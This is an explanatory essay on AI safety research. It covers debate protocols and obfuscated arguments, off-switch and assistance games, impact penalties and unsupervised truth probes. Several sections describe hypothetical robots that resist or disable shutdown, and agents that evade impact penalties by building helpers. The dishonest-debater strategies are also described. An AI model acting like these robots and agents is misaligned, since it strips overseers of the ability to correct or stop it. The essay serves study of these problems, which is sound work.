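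The rule about probabilities keeps a debater from winning by overstating its confidence. Suppose a statement has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead score each debater by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome. The honest debater then averages −0.098 and the dishonest one −0.184, because this score heavily penalizes confident mistakes, even rare ones.

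These rules left one problem that Barnes and Christiano could not fix. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, but neither could find the error.

### An error that neither debater can find

Their simplest example concerns a very large number N, the product of two secret primes. A computer can show that N is not prime without finding those primes. For any prime p above 2, dividing 2^(p−1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^14, which is 16,384, by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 is not prime, and the calculation didn't involve its factors, 3 and 5. Refined versions of this test work quickly on numbers with hundreds of digits, but nobody knows a fast way to factor a number like N.

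Suppose that the dishonest debater claims N is prime. The debate goes like this:

1. The dishonest debater says that N has no factor between 2 and its square root. Both debaters have run the test and know that this is false.
2. The dishonest debater picks a number X and splits the claim in two: N has no factor up to X, and N has no factor between X and the square root. They choose X so that the factor seems equally likely to be in either half.
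3. The honest debater has to dispute one half. They know that exactly one is false but can only guess which.
4. The dishonest debater splits the disputed half in the same way, and the honest debater guesses again.

After ten rounds, the honest debater has a 1 in 1,024 chance of still being on the false branch. After thirty rounds, the chance is about one in a billion. The judge finally checks a single number, finds that it does not divide N, and sides with the dishonest debater. If the honest debater could reliably choose the right half, it could factor N, which would break a widely used form of encryption.

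The judge would struggle to rule out arguments of this kind without also ruling out sound ones. The honest debater's proof that the test works is also long, and the dishonest debater can insist that one of its steps must be wrong without saying which. To the judge, the two debates look much the same. The only difference is that, on rare occasions, a step of the obfuscated argument fails when checked. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a judge who checks 50 at random has a 5% chance of finding it.

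A judge who accepts any argument that survives such a check will accept most obfuscated ones, but a judge who rejects long arguments whenever a critic complains will reject correct ones. Complexity theorists call a protocol *complete* if an honest debater with a true claim can win, and *sound* if a dishonest debater with a false claim cannot.

If there were enough time to check nearly every step, debate would be unnecessary, because both debaters could write out their whole arguments and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read them.

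Barnes and Christiano do not think the example with N would cause trouble in practice. The honest debater could explain that checking the proof is much easier than factoring N, so failing to find an error in the proof is stronger evidence. Their physics questions worried them more because, as far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every question they studied that did not stand out from an honest one. The honest arguments were also long, and some of the trees had around 30 steps before they were even half expanded. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater on a single step.

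They also give a general recipe. The dishonest debater picks a relevant subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. They argue for the subclaim, argue that it supports their answer, and then defend each part in the same way. In formal logic the recipe works for any false statement F. Take some A that nobody can settle, such as "the number of fish in the Pacific is even", and claim two things:

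(1) A

(2) if A, then F

If A is false, (1) is wrong and (2) counts as true, because a conditional with a false first part is true in formal logic. If A is true, (2) is wrong. So exactly one of them is wrong, and nobody can say which. The debater can split each again to get four statements, one of them wrong, and so on to any depth. (A judge would notice the irrelevant fish, which is why the recipe calls for subclaims that sound like an honest debater's.)

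Irving and others had raised the general problem years earlier, pointing out that perfect play might be too hard to compute. The trials added evidence that people can often create this problem deliberately, in ordinary language.

In theory, this greatly narrowed the range of questions debate could settle. Barnes and Christiano had never expected debaters to have unlimited computing power, but they had hoped that an AI's own concepts would let it navigate an argument far too long to write down. They concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, judges can essentially trust only what the debater could verify with that power. In complexity terms, the class of problems debate can settle shrinks from PSPACE to MA, which requires a proof short enough to write out and check with the help of random numbers. An expert can be justifiably 90% sure of something from long experience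 but unable to give any argument that a layperson could check step by step.

### Writing the whole argument out

One reader of *Debate update* suggested that both debaters write out their arguments beforehand, so each can quote the other's unsupported steps. Barnes replied that this works only for arguments short enough to write down.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) accepts that limit and drops recursion. A debater must write out the full argument in terms a human can judge, the opponent points to a step, and the judge checks it. The protocol is doubly efficient because both the debaters and the judge need only a realistic amount of computation. An honest debater with the same resources as a dishonest one can always win. The claim about N is no longer a threat, because nobody could write out a check of every possible factor.

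However, the AI that changed the program would now have to document why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Recursive debate was attractive because it didn't require such documentation.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving, in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, announced a protocol that keeps the recursion but does not require the honest opponent to find the error. A prover, Alice, defends an answer and chooses where the debate goes. An estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely each claim is. In the current version, the debate runs as follows:

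1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities assigns "true" or "false" to each subclaim. The protocol compares what these answers imply about the claim with the probability Bob gave it earlier, and Alice gains if his error is in the direction she named.
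5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debaters return to step 2. In the last round, human judgment replaces the random draw.

Alice's score for a round is:

stake × c × (v − p)

Here p is Bob's earlier probability for the claim, and v is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. c is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Bob's score is the negative of Alice's. The stakes grow by a fixed factor each round, so if Bob lies early and is consistent later, he still loses more than he gained. Alice also receives a small reward at the start if a random draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer.

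Consider again the claim that N has no factor up to its square root. Alice splits the range into ten parts, each equally likely to contain the factor as far as anyone can tell. Bob says that exactly one subclaim is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. This agrees with his earlier view that the main claim is false, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison. Suppose she then picks one part, says that 90% is too low, and the judge can check it directly. With a stake of 1, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 when the factor turns out to be there:

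0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Alice gains nothing from the obfuscated argument, even though Bob never found the factor. To gain from it, she would have to know more than Bob about where the factor is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version. Let d be the depth of the recursion and ρ the factor by which the stakes grow. If an honest Alice knows the answers to her subclaims and her argument meets a further condition called stability, she can expect to earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly all questions, whatever Bob does. Whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that limits her average earnings to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the fraction of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin. If developers train the two until neither can do much better, with Bob always adapting to Alice, she should answer nearly all questions correctly.

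The proof builds this Bob by repeatedly adjusting his probabilities until Alice can't tell them from the truth. Each adjustment uses the true answers, so nobody could run the procedure. The proof shows that a reasonably small Bob exists, but training would still have to find him. The bound on his size contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a split. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

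### What stability excludes

Stability means that small errors about the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion about the main claim. More exactly, suppose the answers to the subclaims are random, and each one taken by itself is wrong with probability at most ε. A split is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion is then wrong with probability at most ρ × ε.

If a claim is true when most of 99 scientific papers support it, and 66 do, about a quarter of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 do, one wrong paper is enough, so ρ is 50. A claim that needs all of its q subclaims to be true has ρ equal to q.

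A dishonest Bob could exploit an unstable argument. Suppose Alice defends a true claim that depends on 100 true subclaims. Bob says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each has a 1% chance of being the false one. This makes the main claim certainly false by his account, but his estimate for each subclaim is off by only one percentage point, so Alice can win very little by challenging him on any of them.

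The protocol therefore gives up completeness for such arguments and keeps soundness. If Bob doubts a long chain of steps, he wins whether or not the chain is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as a condition for usefulness, not safety. They also think people should be suspicious of any conclusion that depends delicately on many imprecise human judgments.

This problem clearly affects mathematical proofs. A proof that splits into halves has ρ = 2 in each round, so after d rounds there are 2^d steps. An honest Alice's reward is then so small that detecting it takes around 2^d debates, and reading the whole proof would take no longer than that.

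The main theorem originally contained an error, according to a revision dated July 2026. The error came from the stability condition, which was defined using the probability of each subclaim given the ones before it. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who were not among the original authors, found the error and fixed it by considering the probability of each subclaim on its own.

### How much did the new protocol change?

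Barnes praised the technical work in a comment on the 2025 announcement, but she did not think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive schemes. She also found the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation*, a bit misleading and believed its authors would change it, but the revised version has the same title.

Jacob Pfau, who also works on debate, asked Barnes whether she had already known that obfuscated arguments threaten only completeness. If so, he thought the result should still significantly change the views of most people who knew of the problem. Or, he suggested, she might think the Bob in the proof was too inefficient to matter. Barnes replied that she had always seen it as a problem of completeness. She said the 2020 post was about how to tell certain honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and that soundness alone can be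 had by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. In her view, the new protocol does not solve the examples in that post.

Irving agreed with Barnes's original comment, and the announcement had already said that the result does not settle whether most questions have stable arguments. Barnes is right about the problem as posed in 2020. But a rule to ignore suspicious arguments works only if somebody can recognise them, and the judges could not. In the new protocol, Alice loses her reward even if nobody identifies the argument as obfuscated. Earlier recursive protocols had no such mechanism for debaters with limited computing power.

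Barnes sees two remaining grounds for hope. One is that the problem may rarely come up in practice, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to build or because debaters can usually find a compact and stable argument for what they know. She doubts they always can, and mentions Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate without any translated examples. The other is a protocol that could tell whether the debaters *would* know where an error was if there was one. They would know in the proof about the primality test, because mathematical concepts let them judge each lemma quickly, but not in the search for factors.

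Other readers questioned the assumptions. One asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the two must have the same abilities, perhaps by being the same model, and that the guarantee fails if Alice is stronger. Another worried about judges with systematic biases, which Irving called a big issue. He wrote that many organisations plan to use schemes like debate to supervise automated safety research, and that people love to be optimistic that a new safety scheme might work.

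*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how developers might argue that a system is safe, requires a protocol without obfuscated arguments and relies on this one. Irving thinks that experiments since 2018, whether or not they used debate, have mostly been too weak to detect the problem. Experiments with language models as debaters have mainly measured whether debate makes a weaker judge more accurate.

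### The limit found in 2026

The three researchers who corrected the theorem then worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) returns to a format in which Alice says which subclaims are true and Bob chooses one to dispute. Bob can also object that Alice's argument is too sensitive, and if he is right, she loses at once.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support her claim, but fewer than half do. At least 17 of her 66 subclaims must be false, so Bob has about a one in four chance of picking a false one at random. If she says that only 50 support it, he objects instead of picking one. For more complicated arguments, Bob can use a standard optimisation method to work out how often to pick each subclaim. He needs to understand the structure of the argument but doesn't have to know which subclaims are false.

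With ρ = 4 and five rounds, Bob catches a lie at least once in 1,024 debates on average, and he would catch it within 5,000 debates with more than 99% probability. Checking the whole bottom of the tree would involve 99^5, or about 9.5 billion, statements. The protocol also has stronger guarantees than prover–estimator debate, because it works on each individual question, not only on average, and Bob can follow the same honest strategy against every Alice.

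Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box that it can consult but not look inside. If even the best way of splitting a claim has sensitivity ρ in every round, finding an error takes a number of human judgments proportional to ρ^d. This holds even if Bob is honest and tells the judge everything he learns. The protocol Barnes hopes for would therefore have to use something the proof leaves out. Li and colleagues suggest that Bob might exploit the limits on Alice's computing power, or that researchers could relax the black-box assumption. They doubt that the established methods for relaxing that assumption would work for people, since a protocol would essentially have to "read the code" behind a human judgment.

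*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) drops the second debater but needs a similar restriction. Chen, Kalai and Xi object that debate assumes two equally able systems, one of which is truthful. Their protocols let a single untrusted AI prove its answer to a weak verifier. In the protocols for general human judgments, the answer must be robust, meaning it stays the same if a small fraction of the judgments are wrong. They cite an earlier result showing that protocols with a single prover need some restriction of this kind. If an answer depends on every one of a long list of unpredictable judgments, the verifier has to check them all.

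*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) makes this more efficient with a method that resembles cross-examination. The verifier restores the AI to a saved state before each question, so the AI can't adapt its answer to earlier questions. In a small experiment with handwritten digits, the verifier consulted the judge, an image classifier, about 76 times to check computations that would otherwise have needed up to 67 million consultations. These computations were also robust.

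Brown-Cohen and colleagues optimistically suggest a way to work within the restriction. Every relevant problem may either depend precisely on each step, as a mathematical proof does, or rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Software could check the proofs, and debate could handle the rest. The physics questions from 2020 do not fit neatly into either group, because the honest debaters' arguments were long chains of steps in ordinary English. Barnes thinks it plausible that those debaters used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

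## How were assistance games and impact penalties broken?

Critics supplied most of the counterexamples to assistance games and impact penalties, usually in separate papers and blog posts, whereas ARC and the researchers working on debate found most of the flaws in their own schemes. Assistance games and impact penalties both address the problem that developers can't write down exactly what they want. In an assistance game, the AI learns what they want from people. An impact penalty discourages the AI from changing the world too much while its goal may still be wrong.

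### Deferring to someone who knows better

In an assistance game, a human and a robot share one reward, but only the human knows what it is. The robot has to infer it from what the human does. (Researchers first called this cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL.) The off-switch game is a very small version. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, and it doesn't know U, which may be negative. It has three options:

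- Act at once, which is worth E[U] on average.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the robot off.

A rational human who knows U allows the action only when U is not negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The main theorem of *The Off-Switch Game* amounts to this inequality:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the robot thinks that U is +10 with probability 60% and −10 with probability 40%:

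Act: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Switch off: 0

Wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting for the human's decision is strictly better than acting whenever the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. Even a robot that is 99% sure U is +10, and otherwise expects -10, prefers to wait, because waiting is worth 9.9 and acting is worth 9.8. Utility indifference requires adding a compensating term to the robot's goal, but this approach does not. The robot accepts the human's decision because it is evidence about U. It would still avoid a lightning strike, which provides no such evidence.

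This reasoning weakens if the human makes mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e in the first example, which beats acting as long as e is below 40%. For the robot that is 99% sure, waiting is better only if e is below 1%. With these symmetrical stakes, the robot defers only to a human who is less likely than the robot to be wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot sometimes should not defer. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats the human's preferences as messages to the robot, and also warns that a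 robot has less reason to defer if it is too certain what an irrational human wants.

Designers can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that is less sure than its evidence warrants is less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

The theorem also assumes that the human can see everything that matters. Suppose a delivery robot can tell whether a bridge is sound, but its owner can't. Crossing is worth 10 if the bridge is sound and −20 if it isn't, and the owner thinks the two are equally likely. The owner therefore expects −5 from a crossing and would stop it. A robot that has seen that the bridge is sound gets 10 by crossing without asking and 0 by waiting for approval. If the owner instead always treats the robot's proposal to cross as a sign that the bridge is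 sound, the owner will never use the switch, so it gives no protection against a robot that has misjudged the bridge.

### A plus sign instead of a minus

Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* examines what happens when the programmers make a mistake. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky action therefore either gains 2 or loses 50. There is a 10% chance that the programmers got a sign wrong, in which case the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

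This robot still treats the human's orders as evidence about θ, but the evidence makes no difference because it rates the risky action above both the safe one and a shutdown for either value of θ. It therefore carries on even if the human tells it to shut down. In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the human loses 50, which contributes 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 to their average loss. The human can gain at most 2 in each of the other 95% of cases, which contributes at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so they expect to lose whatever they do.

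Carey then tried several patches:

- Programmers can hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order. The human tells it to take the safe action and shuts it down if it disobeys, which is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if the faulty robot finds a route that avoids the point where the human can stop it, it takes that route.
- They can give the robot a large reward for shutting down, but this has the flaw that Soares and colleagues had already found: even a robot without the fault then prefers to shut down.
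- They can put the robot on trial. It obeys for a fixed period and checks whether its model predicts the orders it receives. If the model predicts badly, the robot defers to the human from then on.

Carey's counterexample to the trial is a robot that can't tell two actions apart. It gives both the same label and, when acting on its own, always performs the worse one. It predicts every order perfectly during the trial, but if the better action was shutting down, it will ignore all shutdown orders afterwards.

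These robots fall outside the claim, because the theorems assume that the robot has a correct prior and reward function. But people want an off switch in case their other precautions fail. Carey argued that the switch should not depend on every other part of the program being free of errors, and would prefer a small shutdown module that programmers can verify and that the robot has no incentive to remove. Carey thought it quite feasible to describe such a system as an assistance game.

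Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, found a failure caused by a much smaller mistake. Their robot has the right goal on its list, and the human is rational. The robot's only mistake is assuming that the human acts as if working alone.

The two of them take turns building a shape from four blocks, and have so far put one block on top of another. The human wants either a tall shape, which needs one more block on top and one at the side, or a low shape, which needs the next block at the side. Suppose the robot starts with a 20% belief in the low shape. The human wants the low shape and puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted the tall shape would do the same half the time, so the robot calculates:

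0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

The tall shape still seems more likely, so the robot puts the last block on top. If the human had put a block on top instead, the robot would have added one at the side, which also makes the tall shape. The human can't get the low shape from any robot that initially gives it a probability below one third.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's repair is a robot that assumes people choose their moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the tall shape would put the block on top, which nobody building the low shape would do. The robot therefore takes a block at the side to mean the low shape. They prove that one round of this reasoning is enough in games where each goal can have its own telltale action. Other researchers worry about what happens if the human isn't trying to teach the robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot still responds more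 to what the human does, which gives the human more control.

### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky's objection is about what happens after the robot has learned. The robot in the off-switch game defers because the human knows something it doesn't, but it might be able to find this out another way. In the first example, a robot that discovers U for itself gets 6. If it expects the human to be wrong 5% of the time, waiting is worth only 5.5, so it would do better to disable the switch, find out U, and then decide.

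This might be harmless if the robot were learning what people really want. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* is about a robot whose way of learning leads it to something else. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with a robot that thinks humans want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, and gives each an equal chance. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer lunges for the off switch. The robot concludes that blue paperclips were wrong, which leaves two theories. With made-up values, its options look like this:

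| Option | Value the robot expects |
|---|---|
| Make only red paperclips, or only yellow staples | 0.5 |
| Make half of each | 0.5 |
| Let the humans switch it off and pursue their own goals | 0.6 |
| Refuse, find out which theory is right, then act on it | Nearly 1 |

Without the last option, the robot would let the programmer switch it off. With a million theories instead of two, it would have even more reason to submit, because its own guesses would be worth less. The last option removes that reason however many theories there are. No amount of learning will lead the robot to what the humans really want, because that is not on its list. The robot has a reason to protect itself even before it has learned anything, as long as it foresees that it will learn.

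Developers might try to make the robot believe that it can't learn any more about its goal. Arbital argues that the robot has reason to defer only if it expects humans to serve its goal well after they switch it off. Their actions must then be connected with the goal, so the robot can learn about the goal by watching them. If some uncertainty can't be resolved, the robot averages over it and behaves as if it had a single fixed goal. To avoid this, it would have to believe that its reasoning about its goal will be wrong even after it allows for its own error. Arbital suggests that decision theory may provide a way to formalise such a belief.

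Stuart Russell, one of the designers of the off-switch game, replied to the argument through Astral Codex Ten. He said that a robot could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had assigned zero probability to every better goal. If they had left out only the true goal, the robot might settle on one so close to it that people got 99.9% of what they wanted, probably far more than they could achieve unaided. He also asked what harm a robot would do by continuing to observe. He argued that if observing is certain to be harmless, nobody needs to stop the robot, and otherwise it should ask first.

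Yudkowsky answered that the robot stops learning when more evidence isn't worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He thought any learning rule that people currently know how to state would end up far from human values. If somebody did find the right rule, the AI would never need correcting, but it still wouldn't let people correct it.

Astral Codex Ten concluded that the two men disagree about whether a robot could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. They agree that a robot with a fixed, wrong goal would resist shutdown. Russell's point about the 99.9% gives a reason to trust what a well-designed robot would learn, but not to expect a badly designed one to accept a shutdown. Carey's faulty robot shows that a small flaw is enough to produce a bad design.

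### Penalising impact

An impact penalty is meant to limit the damage an agent does when its goal is wrong. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes developers who give an agent a reward function, watch what it does and then correct the function. The correction comes too late if the agent has already broken factory equipment, for example. The penalty is therefore meant to make the agent keep its ability to pursue other goals, in the hope that this preserves its ability to pursue the right one.

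The developers choose some auxiliary goals, which can be random. Let Q_i(s, a) be the most reward the agent could expect to earn for auxiliary goal i after taking action a in situation s, with later rewards counting for less. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Then:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

New reward = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

Both sums run over the auxiliary goals, R is the original reward, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an idle agent could earn 10 on each of two auxiliary goals. Breaking a machine reduces one of them to 2, so the penalty is 8λ/20, or 0.4λ. Taking over the factory raises both to 18, so the penalty is 16λ/20, or 0.8λ.

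The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, to discourage the agent from evading its off switch. If doing nothing would lead to a shutdown, an agent that hides from its owners keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from hiding.

Turner and colleagues tested the scheme in five small grid worlds, where an agent could, for example, push a crate into a corner or disable its off switch. Their full version passed all five tests with as few as five random auxiliary goals, while an ordinary learning agent failed three of the tests.

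Turner and colleagues also published failures of simpler versions of their penalty. One version compares the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted. An agent rewarded for saving a vase from a conveyor belt then puts the vase back to be smashed, because that brings the world closer to the comparison. The full version, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, also has a flaw. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, and future rewards shrink by a factor of 0.996 each turn. Disabling the off switch now gives the agent a value of 250. If it does nothing this turn, it can still disable the switch next turn, which gives a value of 249, so the penalty, which is the difference, is only 1. They fixed this with rollouts, which simulate several idle turns after each action before comparing the results.

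### The helper in the corridor

In early 2020, Stuart Armstrong published a series of posts arguing that an agent can avoid the penalty by building another agent. His clearest example, in *Appendix*, is set in a long corridor. The agent gets a reward when a robot presses a blue button at the far end. Any robot that enters one of the alcoves along the way gains the power to teleport anywhere, which represents becoming very powerful. The only auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button that only a teleporting robot can reach.

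The penalty works well on the agent alone, which zigzags down the corridor so that it always stays two moves from the nearest alcove. If future rewards shrink by a factor of 0.9 each turn, the red button is worth 0.9³, or 0.729, from that distance. One step closer, it would be worth 0.81, and the agent would pay for the difference. But there is a quicker way to get the blue button pressed:

1. The agent assembles a helper from parts lying nearby, without getting any closer to an alcove. The quickest way for it to reach the red button is still to go there itself, so the value stays at 0.729 and there is no penalty.
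2. It switches the helper on.
3. From then on, the agent does nothing. The penalty compares its action with doing nothing, so the penalty is always zero.
4. The helper walks into an alcove, becomes powerful and teleports to the blue button.

(If the agent has to press the button in person, the helper can carry it there.)

Switching the helper on might change what the agent could achieve. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong has the agent program the helper to wait two turns before acting, so that the helper can't interfere if the agent heads straight for the red button.

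Rollouts don't necessarily help. If the simulated turns follow a policy other than idleness, the helper can behave well while the agent follows that policy and do as it likes once the agent deviates. Idle rollouts are harder to evade, because the agent really is idle and the helper can't tell the simulation from reality. Armstrong treats this case like a comparison with a world where the agent never acted, which constrains the helper but not enough.

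Suppose the short route to the blue button now passes beside the red one. Taking this route would make the agent better able to press the red button, so it would be penalized, and it takes a longer route instead. A helper programmed never to press the red button, and to ignore any order to do so, can take the short route without a penalty because the agent becomes no more able to press the red button. The penalty was supposed to limit what the agent could do, but with a helper, it limits only what the helper actually does.

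The penalty on losing ability is harder to evade. If the agent gives its only pair of legs to an independent helper, it can no longer reach the red button, so it incurs the penalty.

An obvious patch is to count the helper's abilities too. The developers would then have to define a helper, and Armstrong doubts that they can. He compares a robot that can only go straight ahead with a boulder rolling past the red button. Neither can turn, so it is unclear why only the robot's power should count. One reader considered dropping the comparison with doing nothing and penalising the auxiliary values directly. Because that penalty does not distinguish people from helpers, the agent would have a reason to stop people from becoming good at the auxiliary goals.

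The trick also works without a helper. An agent that makes itself unable to turn while walking can pass the red button without ever being able to step onto it.

Armstrong's examples have one auxiliary goal each. With many such goals, the helper has to leave the agent's prospects on all of them roughly unchanged, and Armstrong has no proof that this is always possible. He argues that a capable agent would find a way, and that the penalty only has to be lower than it would be if the agent acted directly. Turner did not dispute the basic problem. He replied that an agent can make the formal measure of its power stop tracking its real power, and called this the main open challenge for impact penalties.

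*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adapts Turner and colleagues' penalty to supervise AI systems. It replaces the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ while the system runs, which gives a guarantee about how often bad outcomes happen in the long run. Adjusting λ in the original penalty would not stop Armstrong's agent, because the agent's penalty is zero and λ only multiplies it. The new version could do better if its scoring functions measure what a helper can do. Its long-run guarantee still allows occasional failures, any of which could be irreversible.

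### What readers of the original papers would learn

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hint at both objections in the conclusion of *The Off-Switch Game*. They say they plan to study what happens when the robot's model is wrong, and that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide. The second point is most of Yudkowsky's argument, although they present it as a topic for future work.

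Carey's paper appeared ten months later and responds to theirs by name, so a search for work that cites the off-switch game should find it. Other researchers also reported the result in one sentence of *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a long survey of research directions. Someone who follows academic citations is more likely to miss Yudkowsky's argument, because it appeared on a reference website and later on a blog.

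In their 2019 paper on impact penalties, Turner and colleagues explain the problems with vases and delayed effects and cite Carey's counterexample to assistance games, but they do not mention helpers. Readers have to find the counterexample that uses helpers in Armstrong's forum posts, which came out a year later. He rewrote the series as one long post because readers had not understood it. One reader pointed out that the idea sounded like a comment they had left under Turner's earlier post on the penalty, and Armstrong agreed.

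## Do counterexamples found on paper appear in trained models?

Most of the counterexamples so far, including Armstrong's helper in the corridor, exist only on paper. Under the worst-case standard, a counterexample on paper is enough to defeat a scheme, and critics think the standard therefore rejects methods that could be useful. Sam Marks's continuity proposal, for example, failed on an imaginary predictor that stores the world as a list of sentences. If no neural network that people train works like that, ARC may have discarded a method that would have protected people. The worst-case problem might even have no solution, while some method that fails on strange imaginary predictors might work well on real ones.

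ARC's main reply is that a method fitted to present systems could fail suddenly as they improve. Christiano and colleagues suspect that the messiness of real networks would only delay such a failure. In their caricature, a method works as long as the predictor's Bayes net has fewer than 10^9 parameters. In a messy AI, most parameters would not belong to a single tidy model of the world, so the method might keep working until the AI had 10^12. If so, a method that will eventually fail could pass every test on today's models.

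Testing also misses rare failures. If a model does something catastrophic once in ten billion runs and its developers can run only a billion tests, they have only about a 10% chance of seeing it happen. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of ARC explains that such tiny probabilities matter mainly because they can rise a lot when the model's inputs change.

In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, ARC asks whether a model could produce the same result in two ways that nobody can tell apart. ARC concedes to critics that a pathological example might interest only theorists, and would leave open how to measure likely failures or design methods that fail gracefully. But it finds even exotic counterexamples extremely valuable for its own search.

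An experiment can show whether training produces a bad reporter in specific models, which is what the critics want to know, but it can't refute the claim that training *might* produce one.

### Looking for truth without labels

The simplest reporter that anyone could attach to a language model is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a probe for truth without telling it any right answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The probe gives each a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training reduces this loss:

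loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalizes the probe when the two probabilities don't add up to 1. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and one that gives 1 and 0 has a loss of zero. Burns and colleagues hoped that few features of a model other than truth would behave so consistently.

On ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on the right answers. Starting each prompt with several wrongly answered questions, to mislead the models, had little effect on most of them, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. With the same misleading prompts, CCS got 83.8% on UnifiedQA.

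A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss has almost nothing to do with truth. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, and write h = 1 if it does and h = 0 if it doesn't. Now let the probe output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h:

loss = [h − h]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

This probe scores perfectly, although it detects only animals. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a probe as simple as those in use could behave this way. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model.

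They first added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Probes meant to detect whether a review was positive fell to 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, and many identified the added word perfectly instead.

A more realistic version added the opinion of a character called Alice. The prompt described her as an expert whom everyone copies, but Farquhar and colleagues chose her opinions at random. The probes predicted what Alice thought rather than what the review said. This looks a lot like a human simulator, the reporter that answers with what a person would believe. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may instead only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt.

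In another experiment, the prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic and always answering wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. It didn't include her answer to the last question, so the probes could not get that answer by matching words. Nearly half of the CCS probes still gave the answer she would have given about companies, while answering correctly about everything else. The probes differed only in their random starting values. Two other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answer about companies.

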